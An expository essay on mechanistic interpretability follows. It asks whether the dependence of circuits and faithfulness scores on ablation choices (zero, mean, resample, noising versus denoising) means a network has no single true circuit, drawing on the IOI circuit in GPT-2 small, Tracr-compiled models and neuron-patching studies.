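# Does sensitivity to method mean that a network has no single true circuit for a task?

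## Circuits, ablations and three reasons why circuits disagree

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does by studying its internal parts. Nobody writes those parts by hand, because people specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers' explanations are often circuits, small parts of the network that they think produce a particular behaviour. They test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour remains.

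Researchers can switch off part of a network in several ways, and their choice affects both the circuit they find and the score it gets. Some think this is harmless because using a different method amounts to asking a different question, so the answers should differ. Others take it as a sign that the evidence does not single out one circuit.

### A transformer as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP layers transform the numbers at each position separately. At the end, the network converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each possible next token.

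This structure makes it natural to draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and edges that carry one component's output to another. Because components add to the stream, the output of a head in layer 2 is still in the stream at layer 9, so edges also join layers that are not neighbours. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted about 32,000 edges in it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The count depends on how detailed the graph is. A researcher can also split each head into its separate inputs, give every token position its own node, or use single neurons as nodes.

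A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of these nodes and edges that produces a given behaviour. The best-known example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

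### Removing everything else

To test such a claim, researchers ablate the circuit's complement, meaning everything in the network outside the circuit. Later components still need inputs, so researchers replace the complement's activations rather than delete them. Kinds of ablation differ in the values they substitute.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning inside the network, and later components may rely on the output's average value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation.

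Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over some set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. If a head's output encodes both "a name comes next" and "the name is Mary", averaging over many sentences with different names removes the second and keeps the first. The choice of set therefore matters a lot. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because every IOI sentence contains a repeated name and an average over those would have preserved that clue.

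Resample ablation puts in the activation that the component has on another input. That input may be a random one, or it may be a corrupted input: a copy of the sentence under study (the clean input), altered so that the right answer changes or disappears. Only components that respond to the alteration will show an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, work through several corruptions of an IOI sentence. With "John and Mary … John" as the clean input and "Mary" as its answer, four of them are:

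| Corrupted input | What changes | What the comparison can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now John, who stands first | The right name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now John, who stands second, as Mary did | The right name but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name repeats | Whatever depends on the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name is new and none repeats | All the components relevant to the task |

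A researcher must also decide whether to ablate nodes or edges. Overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes what only one of those components receives.

What remains is to measure the damage. The usual metric for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 IOI sentences GPT-2 small averages 3.56, and it puts the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Faithfulness is how closely the network reproduces its normal output when only the circuit is intact. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, express it for IOI as a percentage:

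faithfulness = 100 × (logit difference with the complement ablated) ÷ (logit difference of the full network)

A score of 100% means the circuit separates the two names exactly as well as the whole network does. The score can exceed 100%, or fall below zero if the ablated network ranks the wrong name above the right one.

### Why "importance" has no value on its own

The same ingredients go into the effect of any single component. Let D be the set of inputs, A the part to ablate, r the replacement value and m the metric. Then

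effect = average over x in D of [ m(network on x, with A set to r) − m(network on x) ]

Leave any of the four unspecified and the expression has no value. An invented head makes this concrete. Suppose it adds 2 to the logit of every name in every sentence, plus a further 1 to the logit of the right name, and suppose that no later component responds to it. On the sentence about John and Mary, ablating it gives:

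| Replacement for the head's output | Change in logit difference | Change in Mary's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | −3 |
| Its mean over sentences with many different names | −1 | −1 |
| Its output on a sentence where the answer is John | −2 | −1 |

All six numbers are correct, but they are not rescalings of one another. Zero ablation does the most harm when measured by Mary's logit, while resampling does the most when measured by logit difference. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) conclude more generally that a component's importance depends on the combination of clean and corrupted inputs, so it is not a fixed property of the component.

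The method also affects how many heads a search detects in a real model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, searched GPT-2 small for the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. With probability as the metric, they detected three of the four when they corrupted sentences by swapping names and two when they added random noise. With logit difference, they detected three with either type of corruption.

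Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, do not treat r as a free choice. They ask how well the model could have done without a given component. A replacement can hurt performance by deleting information, but also by "spoofing", which means passing later components a misleading or confusing signal. They argue that only the deletion belongs in a measure of importance. They therefore search for the constant that does the least damage, and prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less. For the median component on IOI, the effect measured this way was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect, 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect and 17.7% of the resample-ablation effect.

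If Li and Janson are right about spoofing, most of what the older ablations measure on this task is disruption, which is a good reason to distrust raw effect sizes. This does not settle which ablation to use in general, because the best constant can restore any fixed signal that later components need, and a researcher may want to know whether the network depends on that signal. Li and Janson's method also still requires someone to choose D, A and the measure of performance.

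### Two views of the disagreement

One response, which may be called the many-questions view, is that a circuit is always a circuit for some fully specified experiment. Miller and colleagues write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They say a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the machinery that determines that a name comes next should use zero ablation. One who takes that as given, and wants to know how the network then picks the right name, should use mean ablation. On this view, if the two researchers find different circuits, neither has made a mistake, and knowing both circuits is more informative than knowing one.

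Philosophers of science make a more general version of this argument. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one. Similarly, they argue, researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Their examples concern levels of description, but the argument can be extended to ablations.

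Proponents of the underdetermination view accept all of this but think it misses the problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, agree that explanations with different aims can coexist, so they fix the aim, the level of detail and the criteria for success, and ask whether only one explanation passes. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, they found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error but differed on which pathways carry the computation. In its strongest form, the view is that better data would not help, because several incompatible circuits pass the same tests.

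Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that a good faithfulness score shows that a proposed mechanism is consistent with the model, but not that this mechanism, rather than some other, is the cause. They summarize this as "Validation is not identification", and want papers that make causal claims to state the assumptions needed to infer the cause from such a score, as economists do. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that researchers habitually use phrases such as "the IOI circuit", which presuppose that each task has a single stable circuit.

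### Three ways for two circuits to differ

The two views partly talk past each other, because "the circuits came out different" can describe three quite different situations.

Circuits may disagree because the causal question has changed. An experiment's inputs, intervention and metric define its causal question, so changing D, A, r or m creates a new one. For example, in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested twelve neurons with two interventions. Setting the neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with ones from other questions barely changed it.

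Circuits can also disagree because the estimates are noisy, even when the question is the same. A researcher can compute the exact effect of one edge on one clean input with one corruption, but a circuit is supposed to hold for a whole population of sentences, and researchers only ever have a sample. Exact measurement also takes two runs of the network per edge per sentence, or 6.4 million runs for 32,000 edges and 100 sentences. Most studies therefore estimate the effects from gradients, the slopes of the metric with respect to the activations, which adds further error. A cut-off then turns the scores into a list of edges, so a tiny difference in score can decide whether an edge is included. Researchers usually compare these lists with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical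 circuits.

In the remaining case, the question is fixed and every measurement is exact, but several circuits still pass. This is called non-identifiability, and a three-node example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how it can arise. Node C switches on if A or B is on, and both are on for the clean input. If we ablate B, C stays on, so the circuit made of A and C is perfectly faithful. If we ablate A instead, C still stays on, so the circuit made of B and C is perfectly faithful too. No amount of extra data would give us a reason to choose between them. Real networks contain something similar. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name when the usual name movers are ablated.

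In principle, we can tell these situations apart by what would remove the disagreement. If matching the two experiments' settings removes it, the question had changed. If more data or exact calculation removes it, it was noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives an example of each. A better estimator substantially reduced the variation between batches of data from one source, which marks that variation as noise. Variation between differently phrased prompts arose because different sentence templates tend to activate different circuits, so changing the template changes D.

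In practice, the reasons for disagreement are harder to tell apart. If several circuits pass, we would expect instability under resampling. But Méloux and colleagues caution in their statistical paper that instability does not prove that several circuits pass, because finite samples and approximation error can also cause it.

The many-questions view explains only the first kind of disagreement, where the settings differ. If two laboratories ablate the same kind of component with the same replacement values on the same sentences, score the result with the same metric, and still find different circuits, they cannot explain the disagreement by saying they asked different questions. But if zero ablation and mean ablation give different circuits, that is not evidence for underdetermination, since the replacement values differ.

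### What is left to argue about

The network itself is still determinate. Researchers have all of its weights, and overwriting any activation produces definite logits that anyone can recompute. Both sides could agree on the outcome of every possible intervention and still disagree about which summary of those outcomes should be called "the circuit". For this reason, Makou and colleagues treat "circuit" as an operational term whose meaning depends on how a researcher draws the graph, selects the edges and measures faithfulness.

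The three-node example has at least three candidate summaries. The first is either of the smallest circuits that pass, A with C or B with C. The second is the node they share, C, which fails on its own because ablating A and B together switches it off. The third is all three nodes, which also pass, although removing A or B alone would have no effect. Wang and colleagues in effect chose the third option for IOI when they included the backup heads in their circuit.

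An automated search can find a different circuit. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output and permanently drops each edge whose removal makes little difference. Given the three nodes, it would drop whichever of A and B it tried first and keep the other. Conmy and colleagues report that the order in which the algorithm tried the edges affected the result in one of their experiments.

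## A compiled transformer and twelve neurons: where the ablation type changes the question

When two experiments on a network give conflicting results, researchers can check whether both are right if they already know how the network works. They rarely do, except for mechanisms small enough to write down and a few transformers whose weights come from a program instead of from training. These cases are the best evidence for the many-questions view.

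### Two inputs and a gate

The three-node OR gate from Heimersheim and Nanda is one such mechanism. C is on whenever A or B is on, and only C affects the output. A and B are both on for the clean input and both off for the corrupted one.

A researcher can patch activations in either direction. Noising means running the network on the clean input and overwriting one activation with its value from the corrupted run, to see whether this breaks the behaviour. It is the same as resample ablation with a corrupted input. Denoising means running the network on the corrupted input and overwriting one activation with its value from the clean run, to see whether this restores the behaviour.

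In the OR gate, noising A or B alone has no effect, so only noising C breaks the behaviour. Denoising either A or B is enough to switch C on, so all three nodes show an effect under denoising. In their AND gate, where C is on only if both A and B are on, the results are reversed. Noising either input switches C off, while denoising either one has no effect because the other is still off.

| Gate | Nodes with an effect under noising | Nodes with an effect under denoising |
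|---|---|---|
| C = A OR B | C | A, B, C |
| C = A AND B | A, B, C | C |

All four entries are correct. Noising tests whether the behaviour can survive without a node's clean activation, and denoising tests whether that activation is enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these as tests of necessity and sufficiency, and warn that neither result implies the other. Someone who saw only the noising column for the OR gate could not tell it apart from a network in which A and B do nothing.

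Noising and denoising also differ in how much of a chain they identify. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising shows an effect for the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising shows an effect only for the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects everything upstream. Denoising may therefore identify only a cross-section of the circuit, and a researcher who took it for the whole circuit would leave out the head.

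OR gates are easy to build from a transformer's parts. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then

x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With both inputs at 1, the number inside the brackets is −1, and a small change to x or y leaves the result at exactly 1. Conmy and colleagues put such a gate into a one-layer transformer and ran three discovery algorithms on it. ACDC kept one input and dropped the other. Subnetwork Probing (SP), which uses gradient descent to learn which nodes it can switch off, also kept one. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which scores nodes by their gradients, kept neither.

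Running both experiments can recover what one of them misses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 small on the IOI task in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They searched for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then sorted the edges by which search found them. They treat edges found only by noising as inputs to an AND gate, edges found only by denoising as inputs to an OR gate, and edges found by both as inputs to an ADDER, where each input contributes separately to a sum.

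To test the sorting, they removed one or two edges into the same node and measured how much the model's output changed. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR edge did little. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR edges into a node came almost entirely from heads that have the same function in Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit, which fits the idea that these heads back one another up. AND edges tended to come from heads with different functions.

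Using both directions also made the search more repeatable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of them disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, using both methods instead of noising alone reduced the disagreement by about 22 edges with ACDC and about 90 with an algorithm that learns a mask over edges. These figures don't show how much disagreement remained. They attribute the difference to OR gates, where the search order or the mask's starting values determine which input is kept. The sorting also depends on the sizes chosen for the two circuits. If one search returns many more edges than the other, ADDER edges end up in the wrong category, so Chen and colleagues kept the circuits about the same size.

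The OR gate is also the standard small example of non-identifiability, since A with C and B with C are equally faithful. Denoising doesn't change that, but it does supply evidence that both inputs are present, so a researcher can report the whole gate instead of picking one input. Here, asking a second question makes the ambiguity in the first much less troubling, as the many-questions view would lead us to expect.

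### An edge that carries only position

Logic gates on paper leave out most of what makes a transformer complicated. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, comes closer to a real one. It turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer, so researchers know the mechanism before they run any experiments (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023).

One of their programs computes, at each position in a sequence, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It has three lines. The first marks every token that is an x. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the sequence "x a c x" the steps are:

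| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the compiled model, which later papers call X-Proportion, an MLP layer writes the marks, and an attention head in the second layer selects positions and averages their marks. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. The head receives the marks along an edge from the MLP layer. It also has an edge directly from the input, but it uses only the position of each token from that edge. The program selects positions without comparing the tokens themselves.

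Miller and colleagues asked whether this edge belongs to the circuit. Position 3 has the same code in every sequence, whatever the token. If we resample the edge, the head receives position codes from another sequence, which are identical to the original ones. The output does not change, so the edge is not in the circuit. If we instead set the edge to zero, the head loses the information about which tokens come earlier and the averages are wrong, so the edge is in the circuit.

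One circuit is the other with an edge added, so the two do not describe rival mechanisms. The extra edge appears under zero ablation because the task then includes working out the positions, whereas under resample ablation the positions are given. The difference does not come from sampling error, and nobody disputes how this network works.

Until Miller and colleagues pointed this out, the mismatch looked like a failure of the algorithms. Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC, SP and HISP on X-Proportion and on Reverse, a compiled model that reverses a list. Their reference circuits contained the edges that matter under zero ablation, but in their main experiments the algorithms searched with activations from corrupted inputs instead of zeros. They scored each algorithm by the area under a curve that plots correct edges against false ones as the cut-off loosens. A score of 1 means the algorithm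 can recover every reference edge without any false ones.

| Algorithm | X-Proportion, corrupted inputs | X-Proportion, zeros | Reverse, corrupted inputs | Reverse, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| SP | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

ACDC's recovery of the reference circuit went from poor to perfect when it searched with zero ablation, the same type that defined the reference. In 2024 Miller and colleagues instead kept resample ablation for the search and redefined the reference circuit as the edges that matter under resample ablation. All three algorithms then recovered it perfectly on both models.

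This is a clean demonstration for ACDC, which already worked on edges, so only the reference changed. For SP and HISP, Miller and colleagues changed the reference and also rewrote the methods to score edges directly. The original versions scored nodes and then included every edge between two important nodes, which can bring in an edge that does not matter. Conmy and colleagues' results with zero ablation suggest that the switch to scoring edges was needed, since SP and HISP still fell short there even though the ablation matched the reference.

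Conmy and colleagues noticed that ordinary corrupted inputs would hide the parts of these models that depend only on position, and they report scrambling the position codes in the corrupted inputs to prevent this. With scrambled codes, resampling should disturb the edge from the input much as zeroing does, so the edge should belong to the circuit again. It is unclear why ACDC's scores on corrupted inputs were still so low. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the positions stay fixed. "Resample ablation" therefore does not fully specify the question, because whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on what varies among the inputs that supply the replacements.

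Tracr gives each variable in a compiled model its own dimensions in the residual stream, so a reader can see exactly what an edge carries, whereas a trained model may pack many signals into the same dimensions. Lindner and colleagues warn that results on compiled models may not generalise to trained ones. X-Proportion shows that changing the ablation can change the circuit even when nothing else is wrong, but it provides little evidence of how often this explains disagreements between circuits in trained models.

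A similar pattern appears in trained models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes cutting language models down to the components that one task needs. The reduced model needed more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation. The paper's explanation is different, though. Zeroing an irrelevant component may disrupt later ones that the task needs, which resembles what Li and Janson call spoofing. On that account, the extra components are there to prevent disruption. Component counts alone cannot distinguish this from the case of X-Proportion, where the extra edge carries information that the program uses.

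### Neurons that hardly vary

The same contrast appears in a trained language model, where Yavuz's twelve neurons mattered when set to zero but hardly at all when resampled. The study began with a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from a large model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". When 18 random neurons were removed from the same layers, "Scar" was still clearly the most likely answer. Yavuz wanted to know how much of such a group is necessary, and whether other neurons could do the same job.

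The first study used Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, and ten questions about capital cities with two options each, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other. He chose the twelve neurons from two layers, six by the measured effect of zeroing them and six by an estimate of that effect, and intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

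By the usual standards, these twelve neurons were an impressive group. Zeroing them cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons did not change it. Their effects were almost perfectly additive. When Yavuz zeroed the same twelve neurons on ten new questions, the margin fell by 24%. One neuron had the largest individual effect on every question, even when the two options swapped places.

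However, replacing the values with those from other capital questions changed the margin by 1% or less, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter. Replacing them with their average over other questions made no difference either.

The activations explain this. Across questions, a neuron's activation typically differed from its average by 0.12, while its typical size was 2.53. Resampling therefore changes an activation by about 5%, while zeroing changes it by roughly twenty times as much. If the effect on the margin were proportional to the size of the change, a 27% loss from zeroing would correspond to a loss of a little over 1% from resampling, and even that would partly cancel because resampling moves some activations up and others down.

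So the neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about Paris in particular on these questions. The signal probably does not favour one letter either, because a constant push towards "A" would help when A was right but hurt when B was. More likely, later layers use the signal to strengthen whichever answer the rest of the network supports, although Yavuz did not test this.

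The two experiments used the same inputs, neurons and metric, and differed only in the replacement values. Zeroing showed that the model depends on these neurons being active. Resampling gave no sign, across ten questions, that it also depends on how their activity differs between questions. A researcher who ran only the zeroing experiment could easily have reported that these neurons form a "capital cities" group.

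It is less obvious that both answers should be called "importance". Zero is an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also notes, and for neurons that usually sit around 2.5 it is far from anything that normally occurs in the model. By Li and Janson's standard, these twelve neurons have almost no importance on this task, because replacing them with a fixed value, their average, does almost no harm. On the many-questions view, the zeroing result still shows that later layers work properly only when they receive roughly that fixed value. I think both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is over whether a circuit for naming capitals should include a part that does the same thing for every capital.

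Yavuz chose the neurons by the effect of zeroing them, which favours neurons with large activations, whether or not those activations vary. The gap between zeroing and resampling may therefore be larger here than for neurons chosen another way. The gap also does not appear in every model. In the second study, Yavuz again selected some groups by zeroing, but in one model, Qwen3-1.7B, values from unrelated questions did about as much damage as zeros.

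### Different neurons, same settings

The second study used questions that require two steps. Answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires getting from the film to Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and gave them to Qwen3-1.7B, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Google's Gemma-3-1B. For each model, Yavuz kept only the questions it could answer with a reasonable margin, which left 11 for Qwen, 11 for Llama and 10 for Gemma.

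For each chain, Yavuz selected a new group of twelve neurons. While the model processed the two-step question, Yavuz overwrote their activations with the ones they have on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". Patching all twelve flipped it in 10 of 11 chains for Qwen, 10 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. Patching random groups of twelve never flipped it. Part of the effect was general disruption, since activations from an unrelated two-step question also considerably reduced the margin between the two answers.

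Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could measure them all. A few neurons were usually enough to flip the answer. The smallest subset that flipped it on the *Lion King* chain had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma, and on some other chains a single neuron was enough. Yavuz then looked for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons and each flipped the answer alone.

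| Model | Chains flipped by all twelve neurons | Of these, chains with two disjoint flipping subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

The type of ablation cannot explain the difference here, because within a chain both subsets received activations from the same source, on the same question, with the same metric and success threshold.

Someone searching for a circuit fixes everything except the neurons and asks which neurons are enough. In 17 of these 28 chains, that question had at least two answers that shared no neurons. A defender of the many-questions view could reply that two subsets make two questions, because a causal question is partly defined by which part of the network is ablated. That is true when the question is about the effect of a given subset, but someone searching for a circuit has not chosen the subset in advance.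 If each answer counted as a separate question, the view would be compatible with any result and would no longer explain why circuits differ.

Noise is a better objection, though probably not a sufficient one. To save memory, Yavuz ran this study in a low-precision number format, and repeated measurements of the same subset differed by up to 0.5 logits. A subset that only just flips the answer might not do so in an exact calculation. Excluding exact ties from the definition of a flip also reduced Qwen's count from four chains to three. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by their margins and did not check what the model would write. But the ranking of all the subsets by effect was nearly the same when Yavuz rephrased a question, with median correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 in each model. Random error would not produce such consistent rankings, so it is unlikely to account for most of the pairs.

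Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They appeared in 13 of the 15 chains with an original margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This finding is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the Qwen results. The low-margin chains may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to confidence.

There is a simple reason to expect such a link, however. Suppose six neurons each reduce the margin by 1.5 logits when patched, and their effects add up. If the original margin is 4, any three flip the answer, so the first three and the last three are disjoint subsets that both work. If the margin is 5, it takes four neurons, and any two groups of four drawn from six must overlap. Whether disjoint subsets exist can therefore depend on the original margin, even when each neuron's effect stays the same.

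Yavuz's neurons behaved somewhat like this. Their effects accumulated gradually, and the sum of their individual contributions, scaled down a little, predicted the effect of most subsets well. To the extent that the imagined case is a good model, the disjoint subsets are less mysterious than they sound. The full table of effects is definite, and "these six neurons each contribute 1.5 logits" describes it without any arbitrary choice. A researcher has to make an arbitrary choice only when looking for the smallest sufficient group, and much of the research on circuits has a similar goal.

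The subsets are also not circuits in the full sense. Patching them is enough to change an answer, but this does not show that the model can produce the answer with only those neurons intact. Yavuz did not ablate the neurons outside each subset or trace the connections between neurons, and drew every subset from twelve preselected candidates. The second study found two groups that were each sufficient to change an answer under the same conditions, which the many-questions view cannot explain. But it does not show that a network can have two complete circuits that both reproduce its behaviour and imply conflicting accounts of how it does so.

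## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 retested under other ablations

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a harder test for the many-questions view than X-Proportion, which is a tiny compiled model, or Yavuz's groups of neurons, which were not complete circuits. The IOI circuit is supposed to explain a whole behaviour in a trained model. In 2024 Miller and colleagues remeasured the faithfulness of the same circuit under a range of ablations, and the scores varied a great deal.

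### How the circuit got its 87%

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They started from the three name movers, then identified four earlier heads that guide the name movers' attention. Those four heads depend on others that detect the repeated name and pass on the position where it first occurred. The finished circuit also has eight backup name movers and two negative name movers, which lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Each head belongs to the circuit only at particular tokens, so the circuit includes just 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

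To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every combination of attention head and token position outside it and left the MLP layers intact. The average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original.

Faithfulness alone did not favour this circuit, however. A smaller one, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because it did better on a second criterion, completeness. A complete circuit keeps behaving like the network when the same heads are missing from both. For a set of heads K inside a circuit C of a model M, with F for the average logit difference, they computed

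incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

If K is the three name movers, the network's logit difference falls by only 5%, because the backup heads take over. The smaller circuit has no backups, so it does far worse than the network and its incompleteness is high. But Wang and colleagues also searched for the sets K that would count most against their own account. On the worst of these, the 26-head circuit differed from the network by 3.09 logits, and the smaller circuit had similarly large errors.

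The faithfulness test was too weak to show whether the backup heads belong in the circuit. The ablation was the same throughout, so a change of method cannot explain why both circuits looked faithful. The two circuits are also not rival mechanisms, since one contains the other.

### Six choices and a metric

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test by six choices:

| Choice | Options | In the test behind the 87% |
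|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons or other units | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Value | Zero, mean, resample or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Those specified |
| Direction | Ablate on a clean input, or restore clean activations on a corrupted one | Ablate |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | The complement |

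The result we should expect from a good circuit depends on both direction and set. On a clean input, ablating the circuit should remove the behaviour, while ablating the complement should preserve it. On a corrupted input, restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring the behaviour back, while restoring the complement's should not.

Ablating the complement and restoring the circuit both test whether the circuit is enough, but they differ in where information can travel. When we restore the circuit on a corrupted input, its clean output also reaches components outside the circuit, which can pass it on to the end of the network. Ablating every edge outside the circuit on a clean input closes those routes.

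A researcher must also choose a metric. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies from 2020 to 2023 and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. Only Wang and colleagues used mean activations, while the other six studies used activations from another input. Four studies ablated the complement and three restored the circuit. Some studies measured the logit difference, while one on how a small model completes Python documentation counted how often the right answer came first. The published scores of two circuits are therefore usually different measurements.

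### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by ablating nodes, which leaves intact every connection between the circuit's heads, including those the circuit omits. Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, which removes those extra connections, and the score rose substantially. When they ablated edges at the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%, although this version of the test is the closest match to the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.

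A score above 100% means that the ablation removed something that normally holds the logit difference down. Whether this counts against the circuit depends on what we want from it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that a higher score is better if researchers want the parts of the network that help with a task, but 130% is as wrong as 70% if they want everything that affects the answer, for better or worse. The second standard suits Wang and colleagues' circuit better, because they included heads that lower the right answer's logit.

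Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The gap was clear for nodes, but for edges it was small enough to be due to chance. Scores also fell when the test treated every token position alike.

The number of sentences averaged also mattered. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily as they added more. A plausible reason is that a mean over a handful of sentences still contains traces of their particular names, which can push the model towards wrong answers, and these traces fade as the set grows. This would also explain why resample ablation scores lower, since it is equivalent to mean ablation with a single sentence.

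The circuit's score also depended on the order of the names. It was higher on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the second name, than on sentences that begin "When Mary and John". The 87% is an average over both orders.

Even with every setting fixed, scores varied widely between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Some of these extremes are probably not informative about the circuit, because they come from dividing by a very small logit difference. GPT-2 ranks the wrong name higher in 0.7% of IOI sentences, so its logit difference must be close to zero on some sentences. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. Small denominators explain the spread in the middle half less convincingly. There, the circuit overshoots on some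 sentences and undershoots on others, which the average doesn't show. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low spread as well as a good average.

Two other published circuits had similar problems. The Python circuit, in a model with four attention layers and no MLPs, scored much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation when edges were ablated. It scored poorly when the test was restricted to the circuit's token positions, the opposite of the IOI result. Adding or subtracting a standard amount therefore can't correct for the choice of whether to test specific token positions.

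The other circuit recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces its accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling the whole model's activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduces it to 0%, because the new activations carry a specific wrong answer. The isolated circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation, which is a clear example of what Li and Janson call spoofing. This doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

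### The same runs, summarized twice

One of Miller and colleagues' changes did not touch the network at all. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then took the ratio. It is just as reasonable to take the ratio for each sentence and then average, and this gave substantially higher scores. Two invented sentences show why:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
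|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 87.5% |
| Sentence 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 143.75% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.25 ÷ 2.25, or 100%. The average of the ratios is about 144%. The first method weights each sentence by the model's own logit difference, so sentence 1 counts eight times as much as sentence 2. The second method counts them equally, so sentences where the model's logit difference is near zero can strongly affect the score. Both scores are valid, but the 100% hides that the circuit didn't match the model's logit difference on either sentence.

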